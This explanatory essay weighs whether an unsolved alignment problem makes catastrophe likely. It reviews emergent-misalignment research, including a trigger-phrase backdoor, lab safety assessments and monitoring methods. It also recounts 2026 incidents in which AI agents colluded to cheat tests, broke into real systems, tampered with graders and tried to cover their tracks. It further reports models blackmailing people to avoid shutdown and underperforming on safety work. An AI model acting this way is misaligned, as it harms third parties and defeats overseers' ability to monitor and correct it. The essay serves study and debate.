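Two months earlier, Jan Betley and colleagues had published a stranger finding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with an answer that had an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples discussed ethics or politics.

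According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when the researchers then asked it about other things. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how far the effect spread. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

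As a control, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code, but with requests explaining that it was for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, which showed that the code alone had not caused it. In a further version, the model saw insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It misbehaved only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could have judged the model safe.

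Nobody had a theory that would have predicted this, but researchers have since partly explained it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, showed that the effect did not depend on code. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused it, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning caused it too when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though the grader supplied only a score.

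They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns so that people can try to match each to a recognisable idea. Of its 2.1 million patterns, they took the 1,000 that had grown most after the harmful training and artificially strengthened each in an ordinary copy of GPT-4o. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

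Their explanation is that a network learns to imitate many kinds of people when it learns to predict text. Training on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give such advice, because that makes the bad answers easier to predict, and it strengthens the character's other habits too. This would also explain why the security course made a difference, since a teacher who supplies faulty code on request isn't malicious. Some of the models that reason in writing before they answer mentioned such a role, for instance a "bad boy persona".

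Later studies support the core of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training relied on the same small group of patterns, which the model already had before that training. Changing those patterns had large effects:

| What the researchers did | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained the model on harmful examples as usual | 27.7% |
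| Did the same, but kept the persona patterns out of the network's activity | 0.0% |
| Did the same, but removed the patterns only from the changes to the weights | 26.6% |
| Added the persona patterns to a model with no harmful training | Up to 45.4% |

Other details remain in dispute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model not only switches characters but also loses its ability to keep them apart. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. A simple villain persona would not explain the second group, and developers evidently cannot rely on asking a model whether it is misaligned.

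In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on artificial requests and answers made from the same content did. This is somewhat reassuring, because ordinary human writing seems much less dangerous here than data that shows the assistant saying harmful things.

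Repair also took little data. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with code. The internal patterns also gave an early warning, because the toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the standard questions showed any misbehaviour.

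Both sides of the alignment debate can use these findings. Barnett and his colleagues say that when language models misbehave they do so in recognisably human ways, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces alien drives. A model that acts like a villain assembled from human fiction fits that view. But developers had been fine-tuning models for years without knowing that narrow training could have this effect, and the explanation came only afterwards, as it did with boiler accidents. Wang and colleagues add that the misbehaviour was easy to find in their case because they already knew what to look for. In another experiment they trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, yet it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage people's oversight of it.

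### Answers that people cannot judge

Every success so far relied on somebody who could recognise a better answer. In the July 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiment and later led alignment research at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan that reward learning from human feedback would not scale, because it assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. He said this belief was widely shared. He also said nobody knew how to align a superintelligence, or even a system significantly smarter than people.

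One of the people who knew the method best did not count it as a known solution to the harder problem, but he had ideas for extending it. One group of these ideas, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge difficult work, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person listens. Another idea is to judge the steps instead of the result. OpenAI had found that a model learned mathematics better when people marked every step of a solution than when it learned only whether the final answer was right.

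Leike's main plan was to build an AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, and have it work out how to align its successors. Filan raised much the same objection as Gillen and Barnett, that such an AI would already be dangerous. Leike answered that this was an empirical question. Developers could give the AI small, well-defined tasks that require no long-term goals, and test how good it was at lying or at copying itself out of their control. They could also accept a weaker system if it was safer, since an internal research assistant does not have to compete with other companies' products. He hoped to solve the problem by mid-2027. OpenAI disbanded his team in May 2024, after he and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, had left the company.

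His answer is reasonable, but it moves the difficulty to whoever judges whether a research direction looks good. Wang and colleagues describe how that could go wrong. If people can no longer detect bad solutions in some field, training will reward those solutions, and the model may generalise from cheating in that field to misbehaving elsewhere, as the one trained on insecure code did. The two weaknesses would then make each other worse. Nobody has shown that this happens at scale, and their own experiment with cheating on programming tasks produced deception without the broader misbehaviour.

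Researchers had already met a small version of the problem in 2017, when they trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object and had a person judge its attempts from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers corrected this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see. The fix was simple because they knew what a real grasp looks like and could find out where the hand was. People who must judge an AI's plan for aligning a more powerful AI don't yet have a comparable way to check it.

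## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: deployed with alignment unsolved

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on its own, for example by writing and running programs. It may work for hours before a person looks at the result. Companies put agents into wide use in 2025 and 2026 and used them to help build their successors. During those years, the people responsible for aligning these systems said openly that they had no method they expected to work on a superintelligence. This is the only one of the seven cases in which the unsolved problem is alignment itself. However, these systems are not superintelligences, and nobody knows yet how the case will end.

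### Assessments from inside the laboratories

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about later ones. He divided alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means overseeing a system that is smarter than its overseers, who may be unable to tell good work from bad. Inner alignment means getting a system to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. He thought developers had not yet faced the outer problem and had faced only an easy version of the inner one.

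At the beginning of 2024, he estimated the chance of catastrophe from three possible sources of bad aims. Nearly two years later, he reviewed them.

| Possible source of bad aims | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a system with aims of its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training strengthens a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | Developers have met this, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
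| Long training on goals in the real world favours systems that seek power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have hardly met it |

He cut the estimate for text prediction because models kept behaving as predictors even after developers made them much larger. He had almost no evidence about long training on real-world goals. He therefore proposes deliberately creating that problem in a model built for study, so that researchers know the bad aim is there and can see which remedies work. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists study.

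Hubinger also argues that the bad characters researchers have caught may be a poor guide to later ones. A language model can try to play a human-like villain or a misaligned superintelligence. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training on hard tasks discards that role. A stronger model could play it well, and the same training would then favour the role. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher who replied to the post, doubts this because the text models learn from contains no real superintelligence to imitate.

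Two months later Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He relies on automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test by putting it in an awkward situation, such as a shutdown it could prevent only by harming people. Another AI model grades the response. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

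The models of early 2025 worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo about them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models he discusses were willing to blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Audit results then improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level. Simple extra training brought blackmail and similar behaviour down to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

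A model that recognises an audit might behave well only during the audit. Leike's team found a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. After they removed it, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so he concluded that awareness of tests explained little of the improvement. He said he could not speak for other companies' models. In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news summaries.

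Leike does not claim to know how to align a superintelligence. He still plans to hand that problem to an AI that can do alignment research, but he names two possible obstacles. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks that nobody can score reliably and made little progress, and if AI speeds up AI research, there may be too little time left.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, was less satisfied in March. The graphs in his *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) illustrate his intuitions and plot no data. He thinks that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow the written specification of their behaviour, but that this improvement has not kept up with the growing harm a failure could do. People could still trick models into breaking their rules, and models still lied and exploited flaws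 in their tasks. He rejects the idea that an automated researcher could take over the remaining work, partly because companies will keep giving AI more dangerous jobs in the meantime.

For Barak, the best news was that alignment had kept improving even after people could no longer supervise everything themselves. He saw no very significant scheming or collusion among models, so they could monitor other models. He wrote that if models became schemers, it would be hard even to measure their alignment.

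Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the most pessimistic of the four assessments, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on 6 September. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days earlier, was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he worries about whether people can confirm such improvements.

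Pachocki says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI therefore depends on tests, and above all on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that text, so that training gives models no direct reason to hide anything in it. But its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that trainers do have to judge. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

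Pachocki wants the pace of development to depend on confidence in safety. He wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce common standards, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until those standards exist. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that OpenAI reported the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. However, Fortune (2026) reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" within OpenAI over how far and how fast to go.

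All four men work for companies that would benefit from announcing a solution, yet none claims to have one for a superintelligence. This is strong evidence that no solution is known. They disagree about how much that matters, and the disagreement depends on whether people will still be able to tell good behaviour from bad as the systems improve.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* puts the number of attacking agents at 688. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat on the test they were taking. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control*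 calls the attack the first known successful cyberattack by an AI model without human instructions.

OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. They found that many agents acknowledged in their messages that it was outside the scope of the test but joined in anyway. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*, one in five of the agents the investigators examined expressed a clear interest in manipulating evidence.

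OpenAI also reported that agents had cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one about a protein database and another about a spreadsheet. Agents had also tampered with the automated systems that grade them, although this did not affect the records those systems reviewed. OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one rule, since they did not try to manipulate people into helping them.

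The investigators found that the episode began when people accidentally gave some of the agents an impossible task, and the agents looked for other ways to get a good result. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) argues that we should expect this from current training. He says it produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

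Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Adevărul also mentions Meta, and Newsbeast mentions the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet when it should have had none. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

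Anthropic reported a low risk from misalignment for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September. That rating could be accurate despite these incidents, because a model may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still do things that nobody authorised. But Anthropic rated its own model, and any rating based partly on tests becomes less reliable if models learn to recognise the tests.

### AI systems that do alignment research

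The best evidence for Leike's plan came in August 2026, when Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude worked as an automated alignment researcher. Claude searched for training methods that would correct ten known failures in AI models. The types of failure that Anthropic studied include deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to make a model break its rules. Claude proposed, tested and improved methods, and fixed all ten failures without making the models less capable.

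A method can raise a test score without fixing the problem, so Anthropic made three further checks. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen, in an audit that simulates long conversations with a hostile user, and on larger models. Those models were up to 4.7 times larger according to Anthropic's summary, but up to 4.5 times larger according to its full report.

Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, Claude's method closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers' method closed 20%. If a model had been honest 60% of the time, Claude's method would have raised that to 94% and the human method to 68%. The human entries were ideas from experienced researchers, while Claude refined its methods by repeated testing, so some of the difference may come from the number of attempts.

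The experiment followed several smaller ones. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some other failures with very little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studied whether such systems could also help people oversee smarter-than-human models. Anthropic gave agents an open research problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and reports that the agents did better than human researchers.

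These results show that AI can do useful alignment research when somebody can score the answer. That was possible for all ten failures because people had identified them in advance and built tests for them. Hubinger would place such failures at the easy end of Olah's scale, and Leike's team had made little progress on the tasks that nobody can score.

A commenter on Leike's post added that if copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with nobody independent to catch it. Science corrects itself partly because different researchers make different mistakes. Research also involves small judgements throughout, from what to plot to which results look interesting, and people could not check them all.

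Hubinger supports using AI for alignment research, but he thinks people still need to work on the hard parts themselves. He expects people to be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive. Developers also have to align the AI that does the research first, and understand the problem well enough to know what to ask it for.

Garriga-Alonso replied that present models are well aligned, so they can supervise the next generation, which is only slightly smarter, and that generation can supervise the one after it, as in a proof by induction. He also pointed to experiments in which people with some AI help successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model.

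Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and that it has a reasonable chance of working, but he worries about sabotage. A misaligned model that developers were using to design its successor would not need the power to take over the world itself. It could align the successor with itself and leave the takeover to a later, more capable system. He added that progress is smooth but exponential, so each new model is ahead of the last by a larger amount. If capability doubles each time, the gaps grow from 1 to 2 to 4, but the ratio stays the same. Nobody knows whether the difficulty of supervision depends on the gap or the ratio.

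In 2026, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a chain of supervision that works for one model may not work for a large group. In November of that year, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Developers can probably correct this if the cause is that such work gets less attention in training, but deliberate underperformance would be close to the sabotage that Hubinger fears.

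### Whether developers wait for a solution

Any forecast of disaster from unaligned superintelligence assumes that somebody will build it without a known way to align it. If developers reliably stopped when their methods were inadequate, the lack of a solution would lead to delay rather than catastrophe.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is the situation Dickens described, in which a developer skips safety work because a rival is close behind. A pledge that lapses when a rival is close gives little protection, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue development.

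The companies did sometimes pause training, however. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, after its research model had reached the internet.

OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its defences and barred internet access. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

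OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned product based on tests, before the public version could do any harm.

But these interruptions lasted days or weeks, not until someone had solved alignment, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Much of what OpenAI changed in September concerned containment, which limits what an agent can reach but does not change what it tries to do. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

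By then, executives had begun to ask for rules that bind everyone. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay on pacing AI development, listing five things that legislation should include. OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. A company that asks for binding rules concedes that it does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

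The record therefore supports the premise that developers will build AI without a known alignment solution, but it also shows that they react to failures they can see. Christiano predicted in 2022 that commercial pressure would not force companies to solve alignment in time. The agents' break-ins did create pressure because they harmed other companies and embarrassed the developers, but misconduct that nobody noticed would not have done so.

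### Which failures people caught, and how late

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident and later news coverage show roughly how the main failures of 2026 became known.

| Failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible |
| OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July | OpenAI described this in its report of 26 August |
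| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July |
| OpenAI's agents did unauthorised things that affected other organisations | OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September | OpenAI contained the incident and paused training |
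| A weakness in OpenAI's systems could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring | METR and Redwood Research found it in a pilot review and reported it on 22 October |

Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Between those two dates, on 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. As with the rod flaw at Chernobyl, evidence existed before the people in charge acted on it. This is partly reassuring, because inattention is easier to deal with than an agent that nobody can catch. By September OpenAI was responding faster.

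People survived all of these failures and fixed at least some of the causes, as boilermakers did. But boiler explosions were obvious, whereas some of these agents tried to delete or alter the records of what they had done. Investigators can list only the failures that somebody found, so the true number for 2026 could be somewhat higher or much higher. The weakness that METR and Redwood reported in October is a reason to take seriously the possibility that it is much higher, since nobody had noticed the weakness before they looked. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

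Barak had reported in March, as good news, that he had seen no very significant scheming or collusion. In the incidents four months later, hundreds of agents cooperated to cheat and discussed how to hide it. As far as the published findings show, they did not collude with the models that were supposed to monitor them, so his method of using models to monitor other models may still work. But agents that readily share information with other agents are poorly suited to it. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in December that monitoring of AI models was advancing too slowly compared with the models themselves.

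### What present systems show about a superintelligence

Both sides claim that experience with present systems supports them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize argue that the pessimists' theory does not rule out any observation. They say that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to look friendly and many different aims could produce the same behaviour. The Mechanize essay answers that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might have poisoned them, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

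We trust colleagues partly because we know a great deal about human beings and how rarely they poison one another, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that have real power. A present-day AI with bad aims would also gain little from trying to take over, because it would fail. The pessimists' theory therefore never predicted that chatbots would try, and the fact that they haven't tried does not refute it.

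Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pessimists' theory gives a 90% chance that today's chatbots behave well and the optimists' theory gives 99%. Someone who began with even odds should, after seeing well-behaved chatbots, put the pessimists' theory at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. An observation that both theories predict is weak evidence for either. But pessimists who explain away good behaviour in this way can count a chatbot's bad behaviour as confirmation only if their theory made that behaviour more likely than the rival theory did.

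In an exchange under Hubinger's post, informed people disagreed widely about the same system. Hubinger wrote that choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want, after each had learned and reflected much more, would be a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. Yudkowsky answered that Claude had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to matching a human in this respect. Hubinger suggested that Claude would defer to people on such questions. Another commenter objected that a rock with "ask Evan" written on it would then do even better. Neither Hubinger nor Yudkowsky named an observation of present systems that would settle the disagreement, and for this claim the Mechanize charge is fair.

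Other parts of the pessimistic case are testable, and some have turned out wrong. Garriga-Alonso notes that pessimists once expected AI to pass through the human range of ability in minutes, whereas he thinks it will take 5 to 20 years. They also expected a capable AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, and language models mostly do not. Garriga-Alonso resigned from an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought present methods would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Hubinger's estimates are testable too, since he lowered one when models turned out differently from what he had feared. His largest worry is that long training on real-world goals will produce systems that seek resources and power, which researchers can test by training model organisms this way.

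The pessimists also got some things right. Two years before the attack on Hugging Face, Gillen and Barnett predicted that capable AI systems would keep finding new routes to a goal and that people would struggle to contain them. The agents of July 2026 behaved roughly like this, although nothing suggests that they had hidden long-term goals, and the forecast of catastrophe depends on such goals. The optimists can also explain the episode as recognisably human misbehaviour, since it is easy to imagine a group of students cheating on an impossible exam.

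The Mechanize essay predicts that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which, as with Microsoft, nobody can easily shut them down but they cannot take over the world. During that stage, people would notice problems and correct them. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, because people noticed the break-ins, stopped training and repaired their defences. The prediction would start to fail if the delays grew longer or if the worst failures came to light only by accident. Hubinger argues that sabotage could make it fail even if no single AI ever became powerful enough to take over.

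People who accept most of the same evidence still reach very different estimates. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer points out that a 5% chance could still make AI the greatest threat humanity faces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has said that current methods of overseeing AI start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. He thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and serious investment could reduce it to about 7%.

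In 2022 Christiano criticised Yudkowsky for undervaluing lessons from weaker systems, and he has since drawn a grim lesson from the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take control. He also says that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50%. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns against taking comfort when a dangerous scenario includes steps that sound far-fetched. Sceptics used to say that AI would become dangerous only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and companies then found it by ordinary means.

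## What the inference needs in order to hold

The table below briefly answers the five questions from the first section for each of the seven cases. Failure means something different in each case, from a gap in a proof to a reactor explosion, so the cases can't be ranked by how often failure occurred.

| Case | How often it failed | How hard people had searched | Could people see failures and survive them? | Did success take understanding? | Did people go ahead anyway? |
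|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical conjectures | Half stay open for about a century | Very hard for famous ones, little for others | Yes, a false proof does little harm | No, a proof that passes a check is enough | Yes, some theorems assume unproved conjectures |
| Steam boilers | About 1 in 500 exploded each year in the 1880s | Little organised research | Yes, though thousands of people died | No, inspection and strict rules came first | Yes |
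| Rockets and probes | Six Ranger flights in a row; neither Viking landing | Hard, with the basic physics known | Usually seen, and survived by building another | Yes | Yes, after partial rehearsals |
| Nuclear reactors | About one large accident in 4,000 reactor-years | Hard, with about thirty test piles before the first reactor | Yes in small piles, barely at Chernobyl | Yes | No, the theory came first |
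| Image classifiers | Seldom on ordinary pictures, always on altered ones if undefended | Hard, with many failed defences | Accuracy yes, robustness often not | Not for accuracy; unknown for robustness | Yes |
| Instruction-following language models | Seldom on everyday requests | Little, and at first for a formula | Yes, usually within days | No | Yes |
| AI agents, 2025–2026 | Unknown; several break-ins, no catastrophe | About 600 full-time technical researchers | Survived so far, but some came to light late | Unknown | Yes, with pauses of days or weeks |

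### Which features went with success

Efforts mostly succeeded when people could see, survive and correct their failures. People built working boilers, accurate classifiers and language models without a theory of what they were doing. When failures stayed hidden, people overestimated their progress. Designers of defended classifiers did this before 2018, and OpenAI missed early signs that its agents were misbehaving.

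The pattern has exceptions. NASA could not repair the Viking landers, yet both landed safely at the first attempt, after careful measurement and rehearsal. There are also exceptions in the other direction. Progress on robustness has stalled even though researchers have a good common test and a failed attempt does them no harm, and Chernobyl exploded even though engineers had a good theory.

Search effort was a poor guide to how hard a problem was. Mathematicians spent decades looking for proofs before a computer found short ones, and a small group of researchers got language models to follow instructions after a fairly short search.

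The pessimists fear a machine that people can make work without a theory but can make safe only with one. Two of the cases come close to this. Inspection made boilers fairly safe without a theory, but nothing has yet made classifiers fully robust.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

These seven cases are not a random sample. Yudkowsky cited rockets and reactors to show how projects go wrong, LeCun cited the steam engine to show that practice can precede theory, and Barnett and his colleagues point to language models because those turned out well. Histories of technology also favour things that worked, as LeCun's list of examples does.

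The record also cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write about it. A list of failures that people survived therefore cannot show how often failures are survivable, however the cases are chosen.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* shows how easily lists of past cases lead to opposite conclusions. He notes that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. He also notes that an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and he claims that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests about 100%. The fossil record is less tidy than that, but his point does not depend on the claim. Someone still has to argue for one comparison over the other,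 which is as hard as arguing about AI directly.

So the seven cases are useful mainly for showing which separate questions a forecaster has to answer. It would be a mistake to treat the fraction that turned out well as a probability.

### Four numbers behind one forecast

A forecast of failure depends on four numbers:

- *s* is the chance that somebody finds an adequate method in time.
- *b* is the chance that, if nobody does, somebody builds the system anyway.
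- *f* is the chance of failure when people build it without an adequate method.
- *g* is the chance of failure when they have one, for instance because they apply it badly, as at Chernobyl.

The chance of failure is then (1 − *s*)·*b*·*f* + *s*·*g*. The first term covers worlds where nobody finds a method, and the second covers worlds where somebody does. If nobody finds a method and nobody builds the system, there is no failure.

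To use invented numbers, a pessimist who sets *s* at 0.3, *b* and *f* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.1 gets a chance of failure of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 60%. An optimist who sets *s* at 0.7, *b* at 0.6, *f* at 0.3 and *g* at 0.05 gets 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 9%. Both can agree that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence today, since neither estimate depends on anyone knowing how.

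The next table starts from the pessimist's numbers and swaps in the optimist's one at a time.

| Change to the pessimist's numbers | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| *s* from 0.3 to 0.7 | 31% |
| *b* from 0.9 to 0.6 | 41% |
| *f* from 0.9 to 0.3 | 22% |
| *g* from 0.1 to 0.05 | 58% |

The lack of a known solution is evidence about *s*, but hardly any evidence about *f*, which produces the largest change. If people already had an adequate method, *s* would be 1 and the chance of failure would be *g*. Because they don't, *s* is lower, and how much lower depends on how hard they have looked, how good their tools are and how long they have. The lack of a solution may also affect *b*, since developers who know they lack a method might wait. But it does not show what an AI system would do if they went ahead.

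How much the missing solution matters therefore depends on the other three numbers. Each percentage point taken off *s* adds *b*·*f* − *g* points to the chance of failure, which is 0.71 points for the pessimist and 0.13 for the optimist. In the invented example about failed searches, a thorough search that failed cut the chance that the next one would succeed from 37% to 21%. Lowering *s* by the same amount, about 16 points, would add 11 or 12 points to the pessimist's forecast and about 2 points to the optimist's. A slight search that failed cut the chance from 37% to 34%. Lowering *s* by that amount, about 3 points, would add about 2 points to the pessimist's forecast and less than half a point to the optimist's.

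If "probably" means a chance above 50%, the formula also gives a condition for the inference to hold. With *g* at 10%, *b* × *f* must be above the figure in the right-hand column.

| Chance that somebody finds a method in time (*s*) | *b* × *f* must be above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 56% or more | No value is high enough |

Someone who gives a solution an even chance of arriving in time must be nearly certain both that developers would build without one and that doing so would end in disaster. Someone who is sure that no solution will arrive can be much less certain of those two claims, but still has to argue for them.

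The formula simplifies by treating a method as either adequate or not, although developers may have one that works on most systems for a while. It also treats the numbers as independent, but if developers hold back, researchers get more time and *s* rises. Whatever worsens one number may also worsen the others. Someone who thinks the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right should average their two results, which gives 34%. Averaging the four numbers first and then calculating gives only 26%, because it mixes one person's high *f* with the other's high *s*.

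### Published estimates that split the question

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand how power would help them carry those plans out. He gives a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true:

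1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This goes on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
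6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six claims gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the individual claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

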